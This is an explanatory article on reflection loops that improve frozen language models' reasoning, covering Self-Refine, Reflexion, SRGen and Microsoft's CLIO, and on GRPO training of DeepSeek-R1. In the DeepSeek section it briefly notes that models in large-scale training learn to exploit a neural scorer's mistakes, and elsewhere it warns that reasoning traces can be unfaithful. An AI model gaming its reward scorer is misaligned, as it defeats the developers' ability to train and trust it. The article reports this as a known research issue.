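# Reflection loops that guide language model reasoning without fine-tuning

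## Language models, reasoning training and reflection loops

A reflection loop is a program that calls a language model several times on one question, first to draft an answer, then to look for faults in the draft, and then to write a better version. The program doesn't retrain the model, so any improvement comes from how it arranges the calls. *Cognitive Loop via In-Situ Optimization* (Cheng, Broadbent and Chappell, 2025) describes CLIO, a reflection loop built at Microsoft. The paper reports that an ordinary model using CLIO outperformed one of OpenAI's reasoning models on hard questions in biology and medicine. Reasoning models get their ability from extra training that only the developer can carry out. If the result holds up, users could get much of the same ability from a program that they run and adjust themselves.

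### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities using its weights, which are internal numbers. A large model has billions of them. The text a user supplies is the prompt. The context window is the maximum amount of text, including both prompt and answer, that the model can process at once. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* lists a window of 1,047,576 tokens for GPT-4.1, the model in CLIO's first tests. Loops depend on this window because a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed, retains nothing between calls. A draft or critique can influence a later call only as text in the prompt.

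Picking the next token usually involves chance, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. If the model assigns each candidate token $i$ a score $z_i$, the probability of picking it at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidates score 2 and 1, the program picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. At zero, by convention, it always picks the higher-scoring one. A higher temperature therefore gives more varied answers to the same question, which is useful for comparing several attempts.

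Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Post-training is all the training the developer does after that, such as teaching the model to follow instructions. Fine-tuning is a looser term for further training of an existing model, often by a customer with specialised data.

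### Reasoning in text

A language model that answers immediately can do very little computation on a hard problem. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) addressed this by putting worked examples in the prompt. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The example spells out that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, whereas an ordinary prompt would give only the 11. With eight such examples, Google's largest PaLM model set a new best score on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that an instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce the same behaviour without any examples.

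Two control experiments in the 2022 paper help explain why the method works. Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots in place of the steps in one, and write the steps after the answer in the other. Both times, the model did about as well as it did with no steps. Extra tokens were therefore not enough by themselves, and the steps had to come before the answer to help. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window" into the model's behaviour, but said that fully explaining the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

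Written reasoning uses inference-time compute, which is computation done while answering a question rather than during training. Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses it too. A program samples many answers to one question and returns the most frequent. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three samples is then right about 65% of the time. If each sample is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 35% of the time. Voting therefore increases the chance of returning whichever answer the model already produces most often. Because it involves no criticism of any answer, it is the natural baseline for methods that do criticise answers.

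### Drafting, criticising and revising

Reflection loops appeared in 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had one model write an output, comment on it and rewrite it using the comments, with no training at any step. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had the model write down a lesson after a failed attempt and put it in the prompt for the next attempt.

For example, suppose a model is asked what happens to a cell's oxygen consumption when a drug blocks ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the cell's energy carrier, ATP. The model drafts an answer that consumption rises because the cell has to work harder to replace the missing ATP. The program sends the question and draft back with an instruction to find faults. The model replies that the draft leaves out the proton gradient. Protons normally flow back across the mitochondrial membrane through ATP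 synthase. When the drug blocks that route, the gradient builds up and slows the chain of reactions that consumes oxygen. A third call, with the question, draft and criticism in the prompt, produces the correct answer, that consumption falls.

The same three calls can also make an answer worse. A model that had drafted "falls" might, when told to find faults, produce the plausible objection that a cell short of ATP must respire harder, and so replace a right answer with a wrong one. The loop has no independent check on whether a critique is sound, because the same weights produced the draft and the critique.

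Much of the dispute over reflection loops is about whether the model gets information from outside, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) supplied the terms for it. Intrinsic self-correction is revision without any outside information: no tools, no people, no other models and no hint about whether the draft was right. External feedback is any such information, such as an oxygen reading from treated cells in the biology example, or a page from a textbook. Huang and colleagues also ask why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer to begin with. One possible reply is that finding a mistake can be easier than avoiding it. Whether that is true of a given model on a given kind of question has to be tested.

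In their question-answering tests, Shinn and colleagues graded each attempt against the known correct answer and told the model whether it had succeeded. Even this one-bit signal is external feedback, and it is valuable because it stops the model from revising answers that were already right. No such signal is available when a user asks a new question. Han, Zhang and Yang (2026) argue in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that self-improving loops are reliable only when tied to signals from outside the model, but their paper is theoretical and reports no new experiments.

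### Training a model to reason

In September 2024 OpenAI took a different route with o1, a reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of reasoning before answering. The most common method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that either compiles or fails. The model makes many attempts, and training adjusts its weights to make the kind of reasoning that earned rewards more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with a paper on how it had used reinforcement learning to train the model.

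Like a reflection loop, a trained reasoning model drafts, criticises and revises. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 learned to recognise its mistakes and to try another approach when one was failing. The model does this within one long output, using behaviour stored in its weights, whereas in a reflection loop a program outside the model controls when criticism happens and how it is used.

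The announcement also shows why the scoring method matters. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem. Majority voting over 64 samples raised this to 83%, and choosing among 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. The 74% is a Pass@1 score, the share of questions a system gets right when graders mark one final answer for each. Pass@1 does not limit how much computation a system uses to produce that answer. Cheng and colleagues also report Pass@1 for CLIO, but in its strongest setting CLIO runs several times on a question and merges the runs before it answers. A Pass@1 score from that setting can be compared with one from a single model call as a measure of accuracy, but the two require very different amounts of computation.

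OpenAI hides o1's raw chain of thought from users and shows them a summary written by the model instead. It gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding it.

### CLIO and the meaning of "without fine-tuning"

This is the background to CLIO, which appeared in August 2025. Cheng and colleagues object that a reasoning model stops learning once its developer releases it, so scientists can neither inspect nor adjust how it reasons. CLIO builds its reasoning while it is being used. It calls itself on parts of a problem where its confidence is low and gathers the claims from its runs into a graph. CLIO had no tools or outside data in its HLE tests, so those tests are a case of intrinsic self-correction. A successor for laboratory work followed in June 2026, and *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference*, by Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, applied it to the design of molecules.

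Cheng and colleagues say they achieved their result "without any further post-training" of GPT-4.1, which had already been post-trained. Microsoft's *Announcing the GPT-4.1 model series for Azure AI Foundry developers* credits the model with "post-training improvements" and offers fine-tuning as a separate service. OpenAI explains in *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* that it trained the model to pick out information from earlier messages and to attend reliably to the whole of a very long context. A loop that feeds a model its own drafts and critiques relies on these skills. Cheng and colleagues use "base" model to mean GPT-4.1 without CLIO. Their experiment compares a loop around one post-trained model with another model that had reasoning training, so it doesn't show what a loop could do for a model that has only been pretrained.

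### The two tests: HLE and GPQA

The questions in CLIO's test came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe how they put the exam together in their paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 specialists, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees, wrote the questions, attracted in part by a $500,000 prize fund. The organisers first tried each question on several leading models and removed those the models could answer. Expert reviewers then narrowed the remaining 13,000 or so questions to a public set of 2,500, with a further set kept private. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and biology and medicine make up 11%. Roughly a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, and the rest require a short, exact answer.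 A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, marks each final answer by comparing it with the known one, allowing for equivalent forms such as a fraction in place of a decimal.

The HLE organisers kept only questions that the models of the day got wrong, so low scores are partly a result of the design, and they caution that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. That caution applies to GPT-4.1's starting score in the CLIO experiment, 13 correct answers out of 152. The organisers also found that, across several reasoning models, accuracy on HLE rose steadily with each doubling of output length up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell.

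David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, an older and smaller benchmark, in 2023, with graduate-level questions written by specialists in biology, physics and chemistry. Most researchers report results on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with doctorates get 65% of these right, while skilled people from other fields get 34% even with web access. Every question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a public implementation, scores the test by accuracy. One sample question gives the lifetimes of two quantum states, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds, and asks which energy gap would let a physicist tell them apart. The uncertainty principle gives the shorter-lived state an energy uncertainty of a little under 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and only the largest option, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts,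 exceeds that.

OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on GPQA Diamond with no reasoning training or reflection loop, compared with 46.0% for its predecessor GPT-4o and 75.7% for o1. The best score is now GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%, so the test does little to distinguish leading models, though it is still useful for interpreting experiments on older ones. Graders of both tests mark only the final answer, so a system that reaches the right letter through bad reasoning gets full credit.

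### Three claims

Advocates of reflection loops base their case on three claims, all of which appear in *Self-adaptive reasoning for science*, Microsoft's summary of its CLIO work. One is that a loop around a frozen model can match the accuracy of a model that has had reasoning training. As evidence, Microsoft reports that CLIO raised GPT-4.1's score on HLE's text-only biology and medicine questions from 8.55% to 22.37%, ahead of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The strength of this evidence depends on how far the result extends beyond those 152 questions and on the resources each system used.

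Microsoft also claims that loops give users control. A scientist using CLIO can set how readily it flags its own uncertainty, edit a belief partway through, and rerun the reasoning from that point. Only tests with users or deliberate edits can show whether an edit changes the final answer as the scientist intended, and whether it makes the answer better.

The remaining claim is that a loop explains its answer, since the user can read the drafts, the doubts and the graph of claims, whereas o1's users got only a summary. The 2022 caveat about the "interpretable window" applies here too. A reasoning trace, the text that a model or loop writes on its way to an answer, can be complete, orderly and readable without showing what determined the answer. Its faithfulness is the degree to which it does show this, and an unfaithful explanation could mislead a scientist more than no explanation would.

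## How reflection loops are built

The designer of a reflection loop chooses what triggers reflection, what the model reflects on, who judges it, and what stops the loop. The weights stay fixed, so these choices and the wording of the prompts make up the whole design.

The two loops from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, work on finished drafts and finished attempts. SRGen, which Mu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025), reflects while the model is still writing an answer. In *Training-Free Inference-Time Self-Reflection and Cost-Bounded Early Stopping* (2026), Yu, Liu and colleagues focused on when to stop their loop, EvoResearcher. CLIO splits a question into branches and reflects on each one separately.

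| Design | What triggers reflection | What the model reflects on | Who judges | What stops the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | Every draft | The draft | The same model | The model's verdict, or four rounds |
| Reflexion | A failed attempt | The record of the attempt | A known answer, a hand-written rule, tests or a model | Success, or a limit on attempts |
| SRGen | Unusual uncertainty about the next token | The text so far | The model's own probabilities | Three small adjustments |
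| EvoResearcher | Every draft | The draft | The same model | The model's verdict, or a depth limit |
| CLIO | Low confidence in a line of reasoning | That line of reasoning | The model's own confidence | Completion, enough confidence, or a depth limit |

### Self-Refine: draft, feedback, revision

Self-Refine uses one model and three prompts: one for drafting, one for feedback and one for revising. Let $M$ be the model, $x$ the task and $\|$ the joining of pieces of text end to end. The program first gets a draft, $y_0$, and then alternates between feedback and revision:

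$$y_0 = M(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = M(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = M(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

The prompt for each step contains worked examples of that step. Each feedback example points to a specific fault and proposes a specific change. Madaan and colleagues describe a case in which the model wrote a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and the revised program needed only one line of calculation.

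One experiment tested the value of specific feedback by replacing it with vague advice such as "Improve the efficiency of the code", and then removing feedback altogether. On a task of rewriting text to reverse its sentiment, the score fell from 43.2 to 31.2 with vague advice and to 0 with no feedback. In code optimisation, it fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 and then to 24.8. Unrevised code scored 23.9, so revising with vague advice achieved more than half of the gain from specific feedback.

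The revision prompt includes every earlier draft and comment to keep the model from repeating mistakes, so it gets longer each round. The loop ends when the feedback includes a signal that the draft is good enough, or after four rounds. One task can therefore take up to nine calls, one for the first draft and two for each round of feedback and revision. Scores improve most in the early rounds. Averaged over three models, the code optimisation score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 in the first round, then to 27.9 and 28.8 in the next two.

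The program normally returns the last version, which may not be the best one. In an acronym-inventing task, a revision could improve one quality and worsen another, so Madaan and colleagues had the model score each quality and used the scores to choose among the versions.

Letting the model decide when to stop caused a more serious problem in mathematics. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" on 94% of the problems, but it had solved only 74.8% of them, so it approved wrong answers on at least 19% of the problems. The loop raised the solve rate by 0.2 percentage points, compared with more than 5 points when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong. The model could fix some of its mistakes once it knew about them, but it rarely found them by itself.

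### Reflexion: a lesson from a failed attempt

After a failed attempt, Reflexion starts a new one instead of editing the old one. Shinn and colleagues divide the work among three roles. An actor attempts the task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and, if it failed, a self-reflection step uses the record and the score to write a short lesson in plain language. The program stores the lesson in a memory, which is text that goes into the actor's next prompt. Because the context window is limited, the memory usually holds only the latest one to three lessons.

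The evaluator depends on the task. For question answering, it checks the model's answer against the known correct one. For AlfWorld, a simulated household that the model navigates by typing commands, Shinn and colleagues wrote a rule that triggers reflection if the model repeats an action and gets the same response more than three times, or takes more than 30 actions. For programming, the model writes up to six tests and the evaluator runs them.

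One AlfWorld task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In its first attempt, the model found both objects on desk 1 and picked up the mug. It then went to desk 2, which had no lamp, and tried twice to switch one on. It concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. The next attempt succeeded, even though the model again took the mug first. The reflection helped by recording the lamp's location, but it was wrong to blame the order of the search.

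The wrong diagnosis did no harm in this case, but *Honest Lying* (2026) describes a more damaging one. Reflexion assumes that each lesson explains the failure correctly, so a false lesson stays in memory and shapes later attempts. If the lesson is that a workable approach always fails, the model will never try that approach again, so nothing will correct the lesson.

The programming experiments help separate the effect of the evaluator from that of the lessons. On 50 hard Rust problems, GPT-4 alone solved 60% and the full loop solved 68%. With tests but no lessons, the score stayed at 60%. With lessons but no tests, it dropped to 52%. Shinn and colleagues explain that without tests the model couldn't tell whether its program already worked, so it kept making harmful edits. The gain and the drop were each four programs, too few for a precise estimate, but they fit the mathematics result from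 Self-Refine.

When a reflection loop relies on tests the model writes itself, its results depend on how well the model writes them. On one set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the model's tests were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% of GPT-4 alone. On another Python set, only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, and Reflexion scored 91.0%. The two sets were about equally hard for GPT-4, so the quality of the tests probably explains much of the difference.

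### SRGen: reflection at a single token

Self-Refine and Reflexion can act on a mistake only after the model has written it, and by then later steps may depend on it. SRGen tries to intervene just before the mistake. It watches how uncertain the model is about each next token, measured by entropy:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model splits its probability evenly between two tokens, the entropy is 0.69. If it gives one of them 95%, the entropy is 0.20. Models differ greatly in how uncertain they usually are, so Mu and colleagues compare each value with the previous 25. SRGen intervenes when

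$$H_t > \mu + k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of those 25 values and $k$ is normally 4. With a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, for example, the trigger is an entropy above 0.6. The tokens that trip it are mostly connecting words such as "so", "but", "maybe" and "if", where the reasoning can turn in one direction or another.

At such a point the program pauses. Just before a language model scores the possible next tokens, it holds a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$, which represents the text so far. SRGen adds a small corrective vector, $\delta$, to this list. It starts with $\delta$ at zero and adjusts it to reduce a loss with two parts:

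$$L(\delta) = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{CE}}(\delta) + \lambda\,L_{\text{AEM}}(\delta)$$

$L_{\text{AEM}}$ is the entropy of the next token, so reducing it makes the model more decisive. Lowering entropy alone could push the model towards common but empty words. $L_{\text{CE}}$ guards against this by measuring how badly the model, with $\delta$ added, would predict the text it has already written. A $\lambda$ of 0.05 works well and puts most of the weight on fitting the existing text. SRGen adjusts $\delta$ three times, picks the token, and then discards $\delta$.

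In an example hand-picked by Mu and colleagues, one word decided whether a model answered correctly. The model had to find N, given that the first N positive odd numbers sum to 121. Without SRGen, it wrote "The sum of the first N positive", continued with "even numbers is 110", and went on to answer a different question. With SRGen, the next word was "odd", and the model then recalled that the sum is N² and correctly answered 11.

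SRGen leaves every weight unchanged, so it counts as a method for a frozen model, but calling it "no training" is harder to defend because it adjusts $\delta$ by gradient descent. It calculates how the loss would change with each number in $\delta$ and moves each one in the direction that lowers the loss. Developers train a model's weights the same way. Mu and colleagues write in their abstract that SRGen "trains a specific corrective vector" for each flagged token. They also found substantial gains with $\lambda$ at zero, when SRGen only fits $\delta$ to text that already exists. Pretraining also fits numbers to text. SRGen differs from fine-tuning mainly in that the vector is small and lasts for one token.

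SRGen needs access to hidden states and gradients, so it works only with models whose weights are available, not with those offered only through a text interface, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, it adds little running time. On 100 competition mathematics problems, a small model took 1,025 seconds alone, 1,198 with SRGen and 2,316 with Self-Refine.

High entropy signals indecision, not necessarily error, so SRGen does nothing when the model is confident about a wrong token. If the text so far already contains a mistake, $L_{\text{CE}}$ rewards a vector that is consistent with that mistake.

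### Deciding when to stop

Every extra round costs money and may make a good answer worse. EvoResearcher therefore lets the critique end the loop. The model answers, and a second call asks it to check the answer. If the reply is the word CONFIRMED, the program returns the answer. Otherwise it takes the proposed revision and checks again, up to a maximum depth. The user can also set a confidence threshold, and the loop stops once the model reports confidence that meets it.

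Yu and colleagues tested both rules with a DeepSeek model on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multi-step reasoning questions. With the maximum depth set between two and four, the CONFIRMED rule ended 82% to 88% of questions early, after an average of about 2.1 calls each. The minimum is two, because the program has to make one check before it can stop. The rule uses nearly a third fewer calls than a loop that always runs to depth three, but about twice as many as a single answer. It brought no gain in accuracy on these questions. A version that ignored the signal and always ran to depth three scored 71.2%, against 74.0% with the early stop, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

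They also compared the critique's first verdict with the truth on 500 questions:

| | First answer right | First answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Critique confirmed it | 68% | 16% |
| Critique proposed a revision | 6% | 10% |

The verdict was correct 78% of the time, 4 percentage points better than confirming every answer, since 74% of the first answers were right. Yu and colleagues call this "calibrated self-verification" because of the 78% figure. The critique rarely rejected a right answer, which is useful, but it accepted 16 of every 26 wrong ones.

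Yu and colleagues tried confidence thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 on 100 questions, and at every threshold the loop stopped after the first answer to every question. Even at 0.9, when the model had to report at least 90% confidence, only 77% of the answers were right. A threshold can't separate strong answers from weak ones if the model reports high confidence in all of them. Other models may report their confidence more accurately, so a threshold needs to be tested on each model it is used with.

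Stopping is much easier when a score comes from outside. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, studied loops that write code and run it against tests of correctness, speed and memory use. Let $x_k$ be the best score so far, between 0 and 1, $\beta$ the value of a perfect score, and $c$ the cost of another round. If higher scores leave less to gain from another round, their proof leads to a simple rule. The loop should stop when

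$$\beta\,E[x_{k+1} - x_k \mid x_k] \le c$$

that is, when the expected improvement is worth no more than the next round costs. Because the expected improvement depends only on the current score, this comes down to one score threshold that stays the same in every round. With one of their models a round cost about one cent. If a perfect program is worth a dollar, the loop should continue only while it expects to gain more than 0.01.

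Hammar and colleagues found that most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while the cost rose steadily. On 50 new tasks and three models, their threshold gave a better balance of quality and cost than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. The method depends on tests to measure how good the current answer is and on a program that keeps the best version so far, both of which a loop without external feedback lacks. Because the best version is kept, another round can waste money but can't make the answer worse.

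*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) lists rules based on other signals, which stop a loop when successive outputs stabilize or when a generate-and-verify procedure has gathered enough evidence to release an answer. Stable outputs are a weak signal by themselves, since a model can also settle on a wrong answer.

### CLIO: branches that call the same program

CLIO is recursive, meaning the program can call itself on a smaller piece of the problem. In Cheng and colleagues' notation, a state $s$ is a point in the reasoning, and the initial state is the question. The completion function $T(s)$ returns 0 if the state contains a finished answer. The confidence function $c(s)$ returns a number that has to reach the threshold $\tau$. The branching factor $b$ is the number of continuations the program tries from each state. Depth $d$ starts at zero and goes up by one each time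 CLIO calls itself, to a maximum of $D$.

Given a state, the program works as follows:

1. If $T(s) = 0$ or $c(s) \ge \tau$, it returns the state as it is.
2. Otherwise, if $d$ is below $D$, it samples $b$ continuations and calls itself on all of them in parallel, at depth $d + 1$. The model then combines whatever the branches return into one answer, and the program returns that.
3. If $d$ has reached $D$, it samples continuations one at a time, up to $b$ of them. It returns the first that is complete or confident enough. If none is, it returns nothing.

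For the earlier question of what happens to a cell's oxygen consumption when a drug blocks ATP synthase, with $b = 3$, one branch might start from the cell's need for ATP, another from the proton gradient, and another from possible side effects of the drug. Each branch has its own clean context window, so a half-finished argument about energy demand doesn't influence the branch about protons. When CLIO calls itself, it can also change its settings, such as the persona or the problem-solving approach. Cheng and colleagues saw it do this mostly to resolve an uncertainty it had noted. Microsoft reports that it steered CLIO to follow the scientific method for the HLE test, so not all of the strategy came from the loop.

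The rule at maximum depth matters most for accuracy. It excludes any branch that has reached neither completion nor the threshold, even if the reasoning is sound, and keeps wrong branches that the model is confident in. The HLE tests provided no outside information, so the model's assessment of its own work decided which reasoning reached the final answer. Repeated sampling weakens this filter. If a wrong line of reasoning has a 30% chance of passing on each try, it has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three tries.

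The filter also has gaps because the program never checks a synthesis against $\tau$, even when every branch under a state returns nothing and the model writes the synthesis from the state alone. Cheng and colleagues say they made the completion function available only after sufficient exploration, to prevent CLIO from finishing too early. In their pseudocode, though, high confidence alone can end a branch. Yu and colleagues measured overconfidence in a different model and program, but if GPT-4.1 reported high confidence in everything, CLIO would rarely explore a branch deeply.

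Reflection can also go too deep. Cheng and colleagues observed that without a limit on recursion, such systems "continue to goad themselves into further exploration" and over long periods arrive at fundamentally incorrect results. They give no measurements, but the observation is consistent with what happened when Reflexion ran without its tests. They compare the depth limit, which users can adjust, to the low, medium and high effort settings of a reasoning model.

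The cost grows quickly with depth. Suppose $b = 3$ and $D = 2$. The program samples 3 continuations of the question, then 3 continuations of each of those, and then, at maximum depth, up to 3 more from each of the resulting 9 states. That makes at most

$$3 + 9 + 27 = 39$$

sampled states. It also needs 4 syntheses, one for each of the three branches and one for the question as a whole. If each state and each synthesis takes one call, a run can take 43 calls, and this leaves out any calls for checking confidence. If all three of the first continuations pass at once, the same run needs only 3 states and 1 synthesis. In general the maximum is $b + b^2 + \dots + b^{D+1}$ states, so raising $D$ from 2 to 3 increases the limit from 39 to 120, with 13 syntheses. The branches run in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the amount of computation.

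### Merging several runs in a belief graph

In its strongest setting, "more thinking", CLIO runs the whole recursive procedure $M$ times, often at different temperatures, and then combines the runs. With $M = 5$ and the settings above, it produces up to 195 sampled states and 20 syntheses before that final step.

Cheng and colleagues combine the runs by building a belief graph, a network of the claims in all the runs. They avoided the simplest method, pasting the runs into one prompt and asking the model for the best answer, because the result depends on the quality of that prompt and on biases in how the model uses a long context. The belief graph technique comes from GraphRAG, a Microsoft system for answering questions about large document collections. *From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes how GraphRAG works, and CLIO's lead author, Newman Cheng, co-wrote it.

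A language model first extracts entities and the relationships between them from the text, with a short description of each. In CLIO, GPT-4.1 extracts them from its own reasoning. From the oxygen example it might extract the entities "ATP synthase", "proton gradient" and "oxygen consumption", and the relationship that a high proton gradient slows oxygen consumption. GraphRAG merges entities with exactly the same name into one node, and gives a relationship more weight each time it recurs. If the enzyme is called "ATP synthase" in one run and "complex V" in another, it would get two separate nodes. Edge and colleagues say this usually does little harm, because the next step tends to put duplicates in the same group.

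The next step is clustering, in which an algorithm finds communities, groups of nodes with many links to each other and few to the rest of the graph. GraphRAG applies the Leiden algorithm repeatedly to find smaller communities inside larger ones. The language model then writes a summary of each community. For the oxygen question, one summary might cover the movement of protons and another the cell's demand for energy.

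To get an answer, CLIO puts the original question to this graph with a method called DRIFT search. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* sets out three stages:

- **Primer.** The model writes a hypothetical passage that would answer the question, and the program finds the community summaries closest to it in meaning. From these the model produces a first answer and several follow-up questions.
- **Follow-up.** The program searches the detailed parts of the graph for each follow-up question. This gives partial answers and more follow-up questions, and the process stops after two rounds.
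- **Output.** The program ranks all the questions and answers by their relevance to the original question, and the model can combine them into a final response.

Cheng and colleagues say that the graph reduces the influence of a strong but false argument that appears in only a few runs. This is plausible, and the method resembles majority voting applied to claims instead of final answers. If CLIO keeps GraphRAG's weighting, a relationship that appears in four runs counts for more than one that appears in only one. The method also shares a weakness with voting, because a misconception that the model repeats in most runs will gain weight.

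The published tests of DRIFT don't show how well it picks a correct answer. Microsoft loaded more than 5,000 news articles into a graph and asked 50 questions about specific details. A language model judged DRIFT's answers more comprehensive than those of GraphRAG's ordinary local search 78% of the time, and more diverse 81% of the time. An HLE question has one correct answer, and a more varied response isn't necessarily closer to it. The news graph also contained facts that journalists had gathered, whereas the graph in CLIO's HLE tests contained only what GPT-4.1 had written. DRIFT could recover a good argument that appeared in only one run, but it had no outside facts to check the argument against.

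## How reinforcement learning teaches a model to reflect

Reasoning models learn to check their own work even though reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) usually rewards only the final answer. Reflection becomes more common if it tends to appear in responses that reach the right answer.

### Learning from a group of answers

DeepSeek trained R1 with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of DeepSeek's paper published in *Nature*, describe the procedure. For each question the model writes a group of $G$ answers, and a program gives each one a reward $r_i$. An answer's advantage is the distance of its reward from the group's average, in standard deviations:

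$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The right answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. In simplified form, training then changes the weights $\theta$ in the direction

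$$\nabla J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $y_i$ to question $q$. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every token in the answer gets the same advantage. If a right answer contained a false start, the word "wait" and a correction, training makes all three more likely. Training also makes nine sound steps less likely if they appeared in a wrong answer with one slip. These accidental effects tend to average out over many questions, leaving the habits that usually go with right answers.

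A correct answer gets a larger advantage when fewer of the answers are correct. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. GRPO therefore can't teach a model to solve a problem until the model has solved it at least once by chance.

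The full objective also limits how fast the model changes:

$$J(\theta) = E\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Once a good answer's ratio passes $1+\epsilon$, the objective gives no further reward for raising it. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek used a small $\beta$ of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could end up far from where it started.

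An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second model to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. According to the supplement to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, this is difficult when the model reflects, because it may later revise or contradict what it has written. PPO also usually applies the penalty for moving away from the reference model at every token, which can discourage long answers. In DeepSeek's test on mathematics problems, PPO performed nearly as well as GRPO after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage there was that it needed less computation.

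### What happened in DeepSeek-R1

The clearest evidence that reflection can develop this way comes from R1-Zero, an experimental model that DeepSeek trained before R1. Guo and colleagues started from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. They prompted it to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and rewarded it separately for correct answers and for using the tags. They didn't use a neural network to score the reasoning, because models in large-scale training learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

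Each training step used 32 questions with 16 answers each. Over 10,400 steps, the model's Pass@1 score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The answers also became much longer. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, training cost about $202,000, not counting pretraining.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek measured reflection by counting ten words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", in the model's output. The total rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. They also reproduce an "aha moment" from partway through training, in which the model breaks off from an algebra problem, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and starts again from the original equation.

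The word count somewhat overstates the change, because longer answers would contain more reflective words even if the model reflected no more often per page. The spikes in "wait" also came close to step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The longer limit may have contributed to them.

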